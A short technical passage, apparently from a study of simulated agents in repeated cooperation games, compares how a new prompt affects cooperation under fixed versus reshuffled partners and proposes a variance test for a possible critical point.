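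The new prompt doubles cooperation when agents keep the same partners but barely changes it when partners are reshuffled. With fixed partners, the prompt extends the average spell of mutual cooperation from about 10 rounds to 50, whereas reshuffling separates each pair after one round regardless of the prompt. The mean-field forecast is too low at both settings and predicts almost no effect from the prompt.

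Fluctuations in the number of cooperators are a second clue. With fixed partners, they are clearly larger than they would be if agents acted independently, because partners tend to cooperate or defect together. Isolated pairs can't produce a phase transition, so to check for one, the forecaster should repeat the comparison on a connected network at several population sizes. If the variance in the number of cooperators, divided by the population size, keeps increasing as the network grows, the population may be close to a critical point.
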